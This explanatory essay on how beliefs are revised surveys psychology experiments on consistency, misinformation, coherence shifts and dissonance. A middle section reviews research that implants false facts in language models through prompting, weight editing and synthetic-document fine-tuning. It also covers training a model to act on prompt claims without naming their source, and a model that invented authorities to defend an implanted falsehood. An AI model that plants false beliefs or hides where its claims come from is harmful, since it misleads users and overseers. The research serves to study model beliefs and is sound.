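
Coppock and Green found one way to make answers more consistent. They asked people whether they wanted a smaller government with fewer services, and then whether they wanted more spending on education. In the two samples, 30% and 24% gave conflicting answers. The researchers pointed out the conflict to a random half of these people, then asked all of them about five other kinds of spending, on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five). Among those who wanted a smaller government, hearing about the conflict lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.14 in the first sample and from 0.23 to 0.08 in the second. They moved towards their stated principle but on average still slightly favoured more spending.

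This fits the idea that people compare beliefs mainly when something brings them to mind together, but it could also be a response to social pressure. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) reports that reminding people of ideological norms made their policy preferences more consistent, and that a fair number of people with inconsistent preferences knew they were inconsistent. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians' opinions match for a similar reason, since party leaders and commentators constantly criticize them for stepping out of line.

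According to the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt finds that opinions that go together across a society don't necessarily go together in an individual's mind, and that a person's own connections better predict which opinions will change. Researchers who average over many people could therefore miss spillovers that affect different opinions in different people.

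### Conclusions that outlast their evidence

Opinions on railways and banks are only loosely connected, but a conclusion depends heavily on the only evidence for it. People are less thorough than Doyle's truth maintenance system at withdrawing conclusions that have lost their support. Psychologists have found that a claim often continues to affect people's reasoning after they learn it is false, a pattern known as the continued influence effect.

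*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which people read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event. In the best-known version, from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), the event is a warehouse fire. An early message implies that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders there, and a later one withdraws the claim. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many still mention the paint or the gas, even though they acknowledge the correction.

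Johnson and Seifert found that people who read a correction immediately after a false claim drew as many conclusions from the claim as people who read the correction later. Both groups seem to have gone on using the claim after they learned it was wrong. If the problem were that people failed to remove conclusions they had drawn before the correction, an immediate correction should have worked better, because it would have left fewer conclusions to remove.

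*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes two competing explanations. The first is that people remember the claim when they answer, but not its correction. The second is that they have built a mental model of how the fire happened, and removing the paint and gas would leave it without a cause. Both have some support. Corrections work better when they offer another cause, which favours the mental model. Forgetting can't fully explain the effect, because *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) notes that it occurs even when people remember the correction well. Warning people about the effect in advance reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

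According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people who read a correction typically rely on the false claim less than people who don't, but often more than people who never saw the claim. This lingering influence doesn't always appear. *Did he or didn't he?* describes three experiments in which people read something damaging about a person and then learned that it was untrue. The withdrawn claim had a small lasting effect on their impressions in one experiment and no detectable effect in the other two.

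It is also unclear how much of the effect is a mistake. A reader asked what *could* have caused the explosions doesn't contradict herself by mentioning the only cause suggested. She may also doubt the correction. If the first message raised her credence that gas cylinders were the cause to 0.8 and the correction lowered it to 0.2, she would still mention them more often than someone who had never heard of them. That would be reasonable if she thinks such reports usually have some basis. Better evidence of a mistake would come from people who fully accept a correction and still rely on the original claim when making a decision.

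### When doubt about one conspiracy spreads

Conspiracy beliefs seem to be more closely connected. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people talked with the language model GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered with evidence chosen for each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too, although each conversation dealt with only one. Most participants still believed the theory they had discussed, according to *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* in Science News.

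If a general distrust of officials supports all of a person's theories, as Wood and colleagues suggested, evidence against one theory may weaken that distrust and so weaken the others. But the conversation might also have affected belief in the other theories directly, for example by getting people into the habit of asking for evidence. Coppock and Green point out that whenever two attitudes change together in an experiment, we can't tell whether the change spread from one to the other or the treatment changed both directly, unless we can observe the beliefs in between.

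The results of these three groups of experiments are compatible. The newspaper articles changed opinions on particular policies but had little effect on people's general trust in government, which their other opinions might have depended on. The correction in the warehouse story removed a claim without replacing it. The conversations about conspiracies took longer than reading a newspaper article, addressed each person's own reasons, and may have changed a belief that supported many others. A change probably spreads furthest when it affects such a belief, though none of the experiments tested this directly.

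### Changing one fact in a model

Researchers can change a language model's beliefs by adjusting its weights, and early attempts suggested that such changes hardly spread to other beliefs. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". They trained models on invented facts, such as that a fictional person had composed a fictional piece of music. The models could then name the piece when given the composer, but usually couldn't name the composer when given the piece. They could do both when the fact was stated in their context. In the same year Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the "ripple effects" of knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. If an edit gives someone a new father, for example, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. The editing methods of the time mostly failed such tests, and stating the new fact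 in the model's context worked better.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* raised the more basic problem of what counts as a correct edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model made to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model could conclude that the year has a different length, or that something else keeps its length the same. As with the black swan, logic allows either conclusion, so a test that accepts only one may mark a reasonable revision as a failure.

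### Three ways to implant a belief

Slocum and colleagues dealt with this problem by describing, for each false claim, a world in which it was true. Each description was several paragraphs long and included background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. The 24 claims differed in how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Type of claim | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
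|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | With reports of the event, but not with basic knowledge |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | With technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
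| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | With basic science |

They implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, using three methods:

- *Prompting* puts the claim in the model's context and leaves its weights alone. Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive versions for each claim, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
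- *Mechanistic editing* changes the weights that seem to store a particular fact. It needs simple replacements, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, so the researchers broke each description into single-sentence edits.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model further on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. The researchers used 40,000 of these, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

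### How deep the belief goes

Repeating a claim is weak evidence of believing it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They first checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For the false baking temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task is several steps removed from the claim, since hotter ovens wear out sooner and need more maintenance. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

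Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, except with egregious falsehoods. One model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing usually failed, often changing one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent set of beliefs around it.

The second measure was whether the belief survived a challenge. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it and often defended it with details from the invented world, though egregious falsehoods were again less robust.

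A model may use a claim from its prompt without believing it, so how far the claim spreads can't by itself distinguish belief from role-play. One researcher told a Llama model to pretend that a false claim about honey was true, and the model got perfect scores on four earlier tests of implanted belief. An actor can also work out what follows from her character's beliefs.

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal state to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. After prompting or training on synthetic documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. The researchers then tried a harder test on a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted,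 and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 before testing it on the remaining one. These probes recognized most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

Even if a probe can identify a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that style. On all three measures, though, plausible claims were more deeply embedded than implausible ones.

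### Spreading too little and too far

Another experiment used probes to measure neighbouring beliefs in two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. After the smaller model was trained on documents with bad advice about baking cakes, its probability for the false claims, as measured by the probe, rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average probability for 20 likely consequences rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the probability for the false claims rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for the consequences barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.45. Across three sets of false claims, the average for the consequences rose every time in the smaller model and only once in the larger. Some of the consequences followed only loosely from the claims. For example, learning of a new dwarf planet was supposed to make the model more confident that schools had updated their science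 curricula, but it could reasonably remain unsure.

The training also affected beliefs that it should have left alone. In the larger model, the gap between the average probability of plain truths and of plain falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue had no such effect, but training on mathematics lowered the gap to 0.75, so the cause may have been that the text was unfamiliar rather than that it was false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar problem when they asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on synthetic documents about a single false claim became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river.

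Training may also change what a model says without changing what it does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to closely related questions, but not to loosely related ones, and they didn't change behaviour on practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did change behaviour on a practical task, a test of gender bias.

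Slocum and colleagues' models did use implanted claims in practical tasks, but those tasks depended directly on the claim. A cake recipe, for example, has to include a temperature. A fact about factory farms doesn't determine what to do about them without a view of how much animals matter, and the documents may not have changed that view. This could explain why the two results differ, and it suggests that "downstream" tasks are too varied for one conclusion to apply to all of them.

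### Making a model believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a separate round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on synthetic documents about many false claims, with a prompt stating the relevant claim before each document. Then they put new claims in the slot. For example, if the claim was that New York City was the capital of Canada and stood in the Himalayas, they might ask the model for an itinerary for Canada's capital that took account of its altitude.

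An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't attribute it to the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about claims the model had never seen, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 claims onwards, each tenfold increase in the number of claims added about 0.1.

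Part of this increase comes from the second half of the definition, which requires the model not to say where the claim came from. Before training, the model sometimes went along with a claim but mentioned its source. In a smaller test on 80 new claims, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, and in only 8% did it also leave out the source. After training on 40 claims with 500 documents each, these figures rose to 57% and 32%. The model did become more willing to act on the claims, but the rise from 0.09 to 0.86 makes the change in belief look larger than it was. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt, but warn that this could teach it to hide the source without believing the claim any more strongly.

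The researchers therefore looked for signs of disbelief using a technique that translates the model's internal activity into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often when the slot contained a false claim than when it contained a true one. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false claims than for true ones. This supports the view that the trained model had stopped treating the claims as false, at least while it was answering.

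But the beliefs were not very robust. When a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the model gave it up more readily than models trained on that claim alone did. Models often yield to users even on beliefs that nobody implanted. The easiest beliefs to dislodge were egregious falsehoods and claims about events after the end of the training data. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

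### Does a model correct itself?

In all these experiments, the researchers asked how a false belief affects other beliefs. But a model's true beliefs could also expose the false one and lead the model to drop it, as Lewis dropped two of his beliefs about Princeton.

Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing this. They implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions with other facts it had learned. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 words or pieces of words, made almost no difference. In one answer about cakes, it recalled that 350°F was the common advice, compared that with the implanted false figure of 450°F, and chose 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false.

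Models can also keep a false belief by changing other beliefs to fit it, as Quine described. Sutradhar and Roger give an example in which a model invented authorities to support a false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. The synthetic documents make this easier because they supply reasons and background along with the claim. A model trained on them learns a fairly coherent story that conflicts only with its older knowledge.

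The egregious falsehoods are the best evidence that a model's other knowledge counteracts a false claim it was trained on. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Like Lewis, it gave different answers in different situations. It clearly had the knowledge to correct the error, but it used that knowledge only when asked to look for a mistake, and doing so didn't change its weights.

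We can't be sure that the false law was hard to implant because it conflicted with the rest of the model's physics. The original training text must have stated the true law directly many times, and the new documents' conflict with those statements could also explain the difficulty. A better test would use a false claim that no document directly denies but that conflicts with several things the model knows. Researchers could implant it, continue training on ordinary text that never mentions it, and see whether it fades faster than an equally unfamiliar claim that conflicts with nothing it knows. They could also have the model write out what follows from its beliefs and train it on the results, which is the idea behind a method called deductive closure training.

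## How people's beliefs settle into a pattern that fits

Lewis knew that he was revising his beliefs about Princeton, but beliefs can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A juror who leans toward a guilty verdict may start to find the eyewitness more convincing, although she has learned nothing new about him. Psychologists explain such changes with a model called constraint satisfaction, in which beliefs that support or oppose one another adjust together until they stop changing. This can happen without the juror noticing a conflict or feeling uncomfortable about one.

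Theories of this kind go back to the 1940s. Holyoak and Simon (1999) write in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* that early versions lost influence partly because they couldn't specify how a person reaches consistency, and that they generally dealt with only two or three beliefs at a time. With computer models, researchers can now work with much larger networks of beliefs.

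### How ECHO works

One of these models is ECHO, which the philosopher Paul Thagard described in 1989. Each claim in ECHO is a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. The program accepts a claim if its activation ends above 0 and rejects it otherwise. A positive link joins two claims when one explains the other, and a negative link joins claims that contradict each other or compete to explain the same evidence. Every link works in both directions, so a hypothesis and the observation it explains support each other. A special unit with a fixed activation of 1 has a positive link to each observation. This gives observations priority over hypotheses, but the program can still reject an observation that fits badly with everything else.

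Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, set out the calculation. In each round, the program finds the net input to a unit j by multiplying the activation a of every unit linked to it by the weight w of the link, and adding up the results:

net_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i(t)

It then updates all the units at once:

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1 − d) + net_j (1 − a_j(t)) if net_j is above 0

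a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1 − d) + net_j (a_j(t) + 1) otherwise

Here d is a decay rate, such as 0.05, which pulls each activation back towards 0 unless other units keep it away. Positive input moves a unit towards 1 and negative input moves it towards −1, with less effect as the unit gets closer to the limit. Activations aren't credences, and the rule doesn't make them obey the axioms of probability. But Thagard's *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* shows how to build a probabilistic network from the same information that ECHO uses.

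Suppose our visitor to the park can't tell whether a dark bird is a swan or a goose. She sees a long neck and a red beak, which "swan" would explain, and hears a honk, which "goose" would explain. Each positive link has a weight of 0.04, including the links from the special unit to the three observations, and the negative link between "swan" and "goose" has a weight of −0.06. Every unit except the special one starts at 0.01.

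In the first round, the net input to "long neck" is 0.04 × 1 from the special unit plus 0.04 × 0.01 from "swan", or 0.0404. Its new activation is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.0404 × 0.99, or about 0.049. "Swan" receives 0.0004 from each of its two observations and −0.0006 from "goose", so its net input is 0.0002. "Goose" has only one observation supporting it, so its net input is −0.0002.

| Round | Long neck and red beak (each) | Honk | Swan | Goose |
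|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.097 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.411 | 0.389 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Settled | 0.553 | 0.371 | 0.546 | −0.264 |

At first both hypotheses gain strength, because the observations support them. After about 18 rounds "swan" is strong enough to weaken "goose", which ends up rejected. An observation with no hypothesis linked to it would settle at 0.44, but the neck and the beak end above that level and the honk ends below it, even though the visitor has learned nothing new about how well she saw or heard them.

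The harmony score measures how well the whole pattern fits:

H = ½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij a_i a_j

The factor of ½ corrects for the sum counting each link twice. A positive link raises harmony when its two units have the same sign, and a negative link raises it when they have opposite signs. In the example, harmony rises from 0.001 to 0.088. Only the link between "honk" and "goose" lowers the final harmony, because the visitor accepts the honk but rejects the goose that would have explained it.

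### The best pattern is hard to find

Thagard and Verbeurgt also define the problem without activations. A person has to divide her claims into accepted and rejected ones so that the links she satisfies have the greatest total weight. She satisfies a positive link by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other. If the visitor accepts everything except "goose", she satisfies links worth 0.26 out of 0.30. If she also rejects the honk, the total is still 0.26, because she breaks the honk's link to the special unit but satisfies its link to "goose". Whether she should doubt her ears therefore depends on exactly how much priority observations have, which she can't determine from the fit among her claims.

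Each added claim doubles the number of possible divisions. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability. Faster methods can still get close, and one guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible total. ECHO's method has no such guarantee and might stop at a pattern that a large change could improve but small ones can't. In tests, though, it gave the same answers as the guaranteed method except when two patterns tied. ECHO networks, some with more than 150 claims, all settled in fewer than 200 rounds.

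Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that limits on attention and memory might lead people to use something like a cruder method, in which they consider one claim at a time and never go back. If the visitor hears the honk first, she might accept "goose" and reject "swan" before she notices the neck or the beak, and end up with only 0.22. Such reasoning would fit Elio and Pelletier's finding that presenting the same facts in a different order changed which beliefs students gave up, though other explanations would too.

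The model's links join only pairs of claims, so it also can't handle three claims that conflict only when taken together, as Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton conflicted in this way, so a network containing just those beliefs would have no negative links and could settle with all three accepted.

### A libel case with no obvious answer

Holyoak and Simon tested whether people's beliefs shift in this way by asking students to act as judges. In their invented case, an investor named Jack Smith posted a negative message about a struggling software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. The share price collapsed, Quest went bankrupt, and it sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points:

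- whether the message was well founded
- whether it caused the bankruptcy
- whether Smith acted out of spite
- whether he broke a company rule about notifying management first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which isn't

Before hearing about the case, the students rated similar claims in separate short stories and policy questions, on a scale from −5 to 5. Then they read the case, chose a verdict and rated the arguments. The main analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Positive ratings favour Quest. Before reading the case, the students who later decided for Quest had an average rating of 0.37, and those who decided for Smith had an average of −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56.

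Holyoak and Simon call this a coherence shift, because the ratings also became much more closely related to one another. At first, only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive, but afterwards 20 were. The change was especially clear for the two comparisons. Students had mildly agreed both that the Internet resembles a newspaper and that it resembles a telephone system, and the two ratings had a weak positive correlation of 0.28. After the verdict, the correlation was −0.65. Students who agreed more with one comparison now tended to agree less with the other, even though the Internet could resemble both.

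The researchers argue that the shift helps produce the decision and doesn't just justify it afterwards. They told some students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and had them rate the arguments in the meantime. Nearly all of the shift had already happened by then. But these students had just said which side they leaned towards, and only 6 of the 30 later changed sides, so many may have more or less decided before they rated anything.

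Ordinary persuasion could also explain much of this first result, since students who found the new arguments for Quest convincing would both rate them highly and decide for Quest. In a later experiment, Holyoak and Simon therefore varied one fact about Smith. Half of 64 students read that he had a history of unscrupulous attacks on companies, and the other half read that he had a history of honest criticism. Of those who read about the unscrupulous Smith, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of the others. The students who read about the unscrupulous Smith also rated points other than his motives more favourably to Quest.

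*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes this as an effect on all five other points, which it says had "little or no logical relation" to Smith's past conduct. In the original results, the effect was clear only for whether the message was true, whether it caused the bankruptcy and whether Smith broke the rule. Smith's history of unfounded attacks seems relevant to the first of these and perhaps the third. The differences on the regulation of speech and the comparison with newspapers, the points least connected with Smith's character, were in the predicted direction but weren't statistically significant when tested separately. A statistical model of the whole network showed small indirect effects on these two points and on a second lawsuit that the students judged afterwards. This model fitted the data better than an alternative in which Smith's history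 only damaged his credibility, but 64 people is a small sample for a network of this size.

### When a shift bends the evidence

Changing one's view of some evidence because of other evidence can be rational. In one of two studies that Simon and colleagues published in 2004, people judged a man accused of stealing from his employer. Simon and Read report that adding DNA evidence against him led to more guilty verdicts and also made people trust the eyewitness more and the man's alibi less. The eyewitness had identified the man, so if he is guilty, the witness was probably right. A juror who thought the witness had an 80% chance of being right should therefore trust the witness more as the DNA convinces her that the man did it.

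If a juror decides that a witness must have excellent eyesight because the DNA agrees with him, and then treats his eyesight as a further reason to convict, she is mistakenly counting the DNA evidence twice. This can happen without her noticing in a network of beliefs with two-way links, because confidence in the verdict strengthens the arguments for it, which then increase her confidence in the verdict.

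The other 2004 study is better evidence that people distort their judgments. People chose between two job offers, and some of them learned that one of the offices was in a fun part of town. Those people chose that job more often, and they also changed how they valued the size of the office, the salary and the holidays. The location was a good reason to take the job, but it didn't make a given salary any better.

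The students in the libel case were also surprisingly confident. Three-quarters gave their confidence one of the two highest ratings, even though they had split almost evenly on the verdict. If the case had a correct verdict, at most 26 of the 48 students found it, so at least 10 of the 36 highly confident ones were wrong. According to Simon and Read, people whose ratings shift more tend to be more confident. People naturally feel sure when they end up with every argument on one side, but their own reasoning produced part of that agreement.

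People also tend not to realize that their views have changed. In the experiment with two versions of Smith, students tried to recall their original ratings about half an hour later. Those who decided for Quest recalled ratings that averaged 0.16, when their original ratings had averaged −0.10. For those who decided for Smith, the recalled average was −0.81 and the original was −0.34. Simon and Read report that people still misremembered in a later study that paid them for accuracy. People who believe their views have barely changed have no reason to ask whether the evidence justified the change.

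### One process behind many biases?

Simon and Read think this process explains many known biases, including confirmation bias, in which people judge new evidence by how well it fits what they already believe. They also use an older study to show that coherence is different from good reasoning. People read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid and then discovers that Jim wrote some poems he loves. When asked how Bob would react, 46% said he would think better of Jim, and 29% said he would think worse of the poems. Either change makes Bob's opinions fit together, but Simon and Read consider only the first reasonable, since the quality of a poem doesn't depend on who wrote it.

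They used ECHO to reproduce a well-known experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better conducted, and both groups became more extreme in their views. To simulate a supporter, they linked the special unit to the person's existing attitude rather than to the observations. The network then settled on accepting the favourable study and rejecting the other.

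The same program can therefore model good science or prejudice, depending on which claims get priority. Thagard and Verbeurgt's explanation of why a coherent set of beliefs might also be true depends on giving priority to observations. The results also depend on the researchers, who choose the links and usually the weights. Holyoak and Simon acknowledge that their model explains how a network settles but not how people construct one. So a simulation that matches a known result shows that the process could have produced it, but not that it did. In a case about a student accused of cheating, the activations in Simon and Read's model correlated at 0.68 with people's average ratings. This is a fairly good match, but predicting the ratings before collecting them would be a harder test.

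The framework makes some predictions that researchers can test without building a network. Weakly held beliefs should shift more than strongly held ones, and changing one belief should affect others tied to the same conclusion, even if they aren't logically connected. An observational study during the 1991 Gulf War found a similar pattern in political attitudes. People who came to think worse of Saddam Hussein also tended to become less supportive of pacifism. But the researchers didn't control what changed people's minds, so news about the war may have affected both attitudes directly.

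These results seem to conflict with Coppock and Green's, whose newspaper articles changed opinions on one policy and left other opinions almost untouched. Before the students read the libel case, their opinions on its six points were almost unrelated too. The difference may be that the students then had to make a single decision, with all six points counting for or against it, while nobody in the newspaper experiments had to reach a verdict that depended on both railways and banks. If so, people feel a pull towards coherence only when a question connects some of their beliefs, and it may affect only those beliefs.

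### Adjusting principles and judgments deliberately

Philosophers recommend a deliberate version of the same process. Nelson Goodman proposed that we justify rules of logic by adjusting the rules and the particular inferences we accept to fit each other. In 1971 John Rawls applied the idea to ethics. A person starts with moral principles and judgments about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels later argued for a wider version, in which the person also considers relevant theories about the world.

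For example, someone might believe that killing any creature that can suffer is wrong, and that eating chicken is fine. If she learns that chickens can suffer, she has to give up the principle or the judgment, or perhaps qualify one of them. As with the black swan, consistency doesn't determine which. A person who is more confident of the principle may become a vegetarian, another who is more confident of the judgment may keep eating chicken, and both can end in equilibrium.

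Critics therefore object that people who start with different beliefs may settle on different beliefs, and that the method gives no way to tell who is right. The libel case is a small example, in which students read the same documents and reached two opposite positions, each fairly coherent. In the first experiment, the only earlier rating that significantly predicted which side they would choose was whether the law should regulate communication on the Internet. Students who later decided for Quest gave this an average rating of 1.96, and those who decided for Smith gave it −1.09. In Holyoak and Simon's simulation, a slightly stronger objection to regulation than to the other claims was enough to shift the network towards Smith.

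Daniels's wider version might bring people closer to agreement by giving them more shared beliefs to reason from. But it also gives them more beliefs to adjust, possibly in different directions. In science, observations can limit how far two coherent theories diverge. Thagard and Verbeurgt think the problem is more serious in ethics because it isn't obvious what would take the place of observations, although some moral disagreements depend on facts people can check. Similarly, training a language model on its own reflections might only make its starting views more coherent.

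The deliberate method has one advantage over the automatic process, which is that a person can record her starting points. If she writes down her judgments about particular cases, and how sure she is of each, before she considers a principle, she can later see which ones she changed and ask whether she had a reason. The students in the libel case had no such record, and their memories had shifted towards their verdicts.

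## Whether the discomfort of inconsistency drives revision

The students in the libel case changed their ratings largely without noticing, and the constraint satisfaction model doesn't require them to have felt anything. But in 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed, in his theory of cognitive dissonance, that inconsistent thoughts put a person in an unpleasant state, called dissonance, and that people revise their beliefs to relieve it.

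A smoker who believes that smoking will probably kill her might decide that the risk is exaggerated, which changes a belief. She might add a belief, such as that cigarettes keep her calm, or give one less weight by telling herself that she never much wanted to live to old age. She could also stop smoking, though that is harder.

Reducing dissonance is different from repairing a logical inconsistency. "I smoke" and "smoking will probably kill me" can both be true, so the smoker's beliefs are consistent and AGM doesn't require her to give up either. Lewis, by contrast, could become consistent only by giving up a belief about Princeton, whether or not the conflict bothered him. If Festinger is right, people also revise beliefs when logic doesn't require it, and may give up true ones. They would also have no motive to remove a contradiction that doesn't bother them.

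### Paying students to lie

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the theory on people who say something they don't believe. They assumed that the amount of dissonance depends on the ratio D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what a person said and C is the total weight of the thoughts that fit with it, such as her reasons for saying it. Suppose her real opinion adds 3 to D. A small payment that adds 1 to C gives a ratio of 3/4, while a large payment that adds 6 gives a ratio of 1/3. A larger payment should therefore change her opinion less.

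The participants were 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said the experiment was over and claimed that it compared people who had heard in advance that the tasks were fun with people who had heard nothing.

Students in the control group went straight to an interview. The experimenter told the others that the assistant who usually praised the tasks to the next participant couldn't come. He offered them either $1 or $20 to fill in and to be on call in future. The "next participant", a student working for the researchers, mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the men assured her that it was interesting. They then went to the interview, which they thought was part of a survey by the psychology department.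 The interviewer didn't know which group they were in.

| Rating, from −5 to 5 | Control | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | 1.35 | −0.05 |
| Desire to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | 1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who had lied for $1 rated the tasks 1.4 points more enjoyable than those who had lied for $20, as the theory predicted. Festinger and Carlsmith also checked whether the $1 group had talked themselves into liking the tasks by trying harder to persuade the woman. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters judged the $20 group to be slightly more persuasive, if anything.

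The result is less secure than its fame suggests. The final analysis included only 20 students per group, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.7 points for the difference in enjoyment between the two paid groups. These two groups did not differ statistically significantly on the second question.

Festinger and Carlsmith also left out 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some were suspicious and some refused the money, but two in the $1 group told the woman that the tasks were really boring, and another asked for her phone number so he could explain. These three presumably hadn't persuaded themselves that the tasks were fun. If all 11 had given the control group's average rating, including them would have reduced the difference from 1.4 points to 1.0.

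### Discomfort or inference?

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem offered an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes from what they do, much as an observer would. An observer who knows a man was paid $1 to praise a task might well conclude that he enjoyed it. If the man was paid $20, the observer would attribute the praise to the money. Bem thought the students had drawn the same conclusions about themselves.

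In Bem's account, the students had no conflict to resolve. They had only a weak sense of how much they had enjoyed the tasks, so they used their own behaviour as evidence. This is an understandable way to reason, though it may have misled them. Festinger and Carlsmith's ratings can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same pattern and nobody measured how uncomfortable the students felt.

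In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked for the discomfort more directly. They gave people a placebo before asking them to write an essay against their own opinion. Those told that the pill would make them tense changed their opinions less, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Bem's theory doesn't easily explain this, since the pill shouldn't affect what people infer from having written the essay. But the experiment relied on essay writing, a method that has since done badly in a much larger test.

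### Repeating the essay experiment

In the essay-writing version of the experiment, students write in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researchers tell some students that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to write. An instruction should work like the $20 payment, because it gives students a reason for writing the essay that is unrelated to their opinions. Both Festinger's theory and Bem's therefore predict that students who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more.

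Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in many laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, using a design based on an earlier experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper. Some participants wrote against their own opinion with a high degree of choice, some did so with little choice, and others wrote a neutral essay. A planned re-analysis of the data, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, covers 3,822 people in 18 countries.

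Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference in attitudes between the high-choice and low-choice groups. But people who wrote against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay. The pattern was the same when the researchers changed the rules for excluding participants or the measure of attitude.

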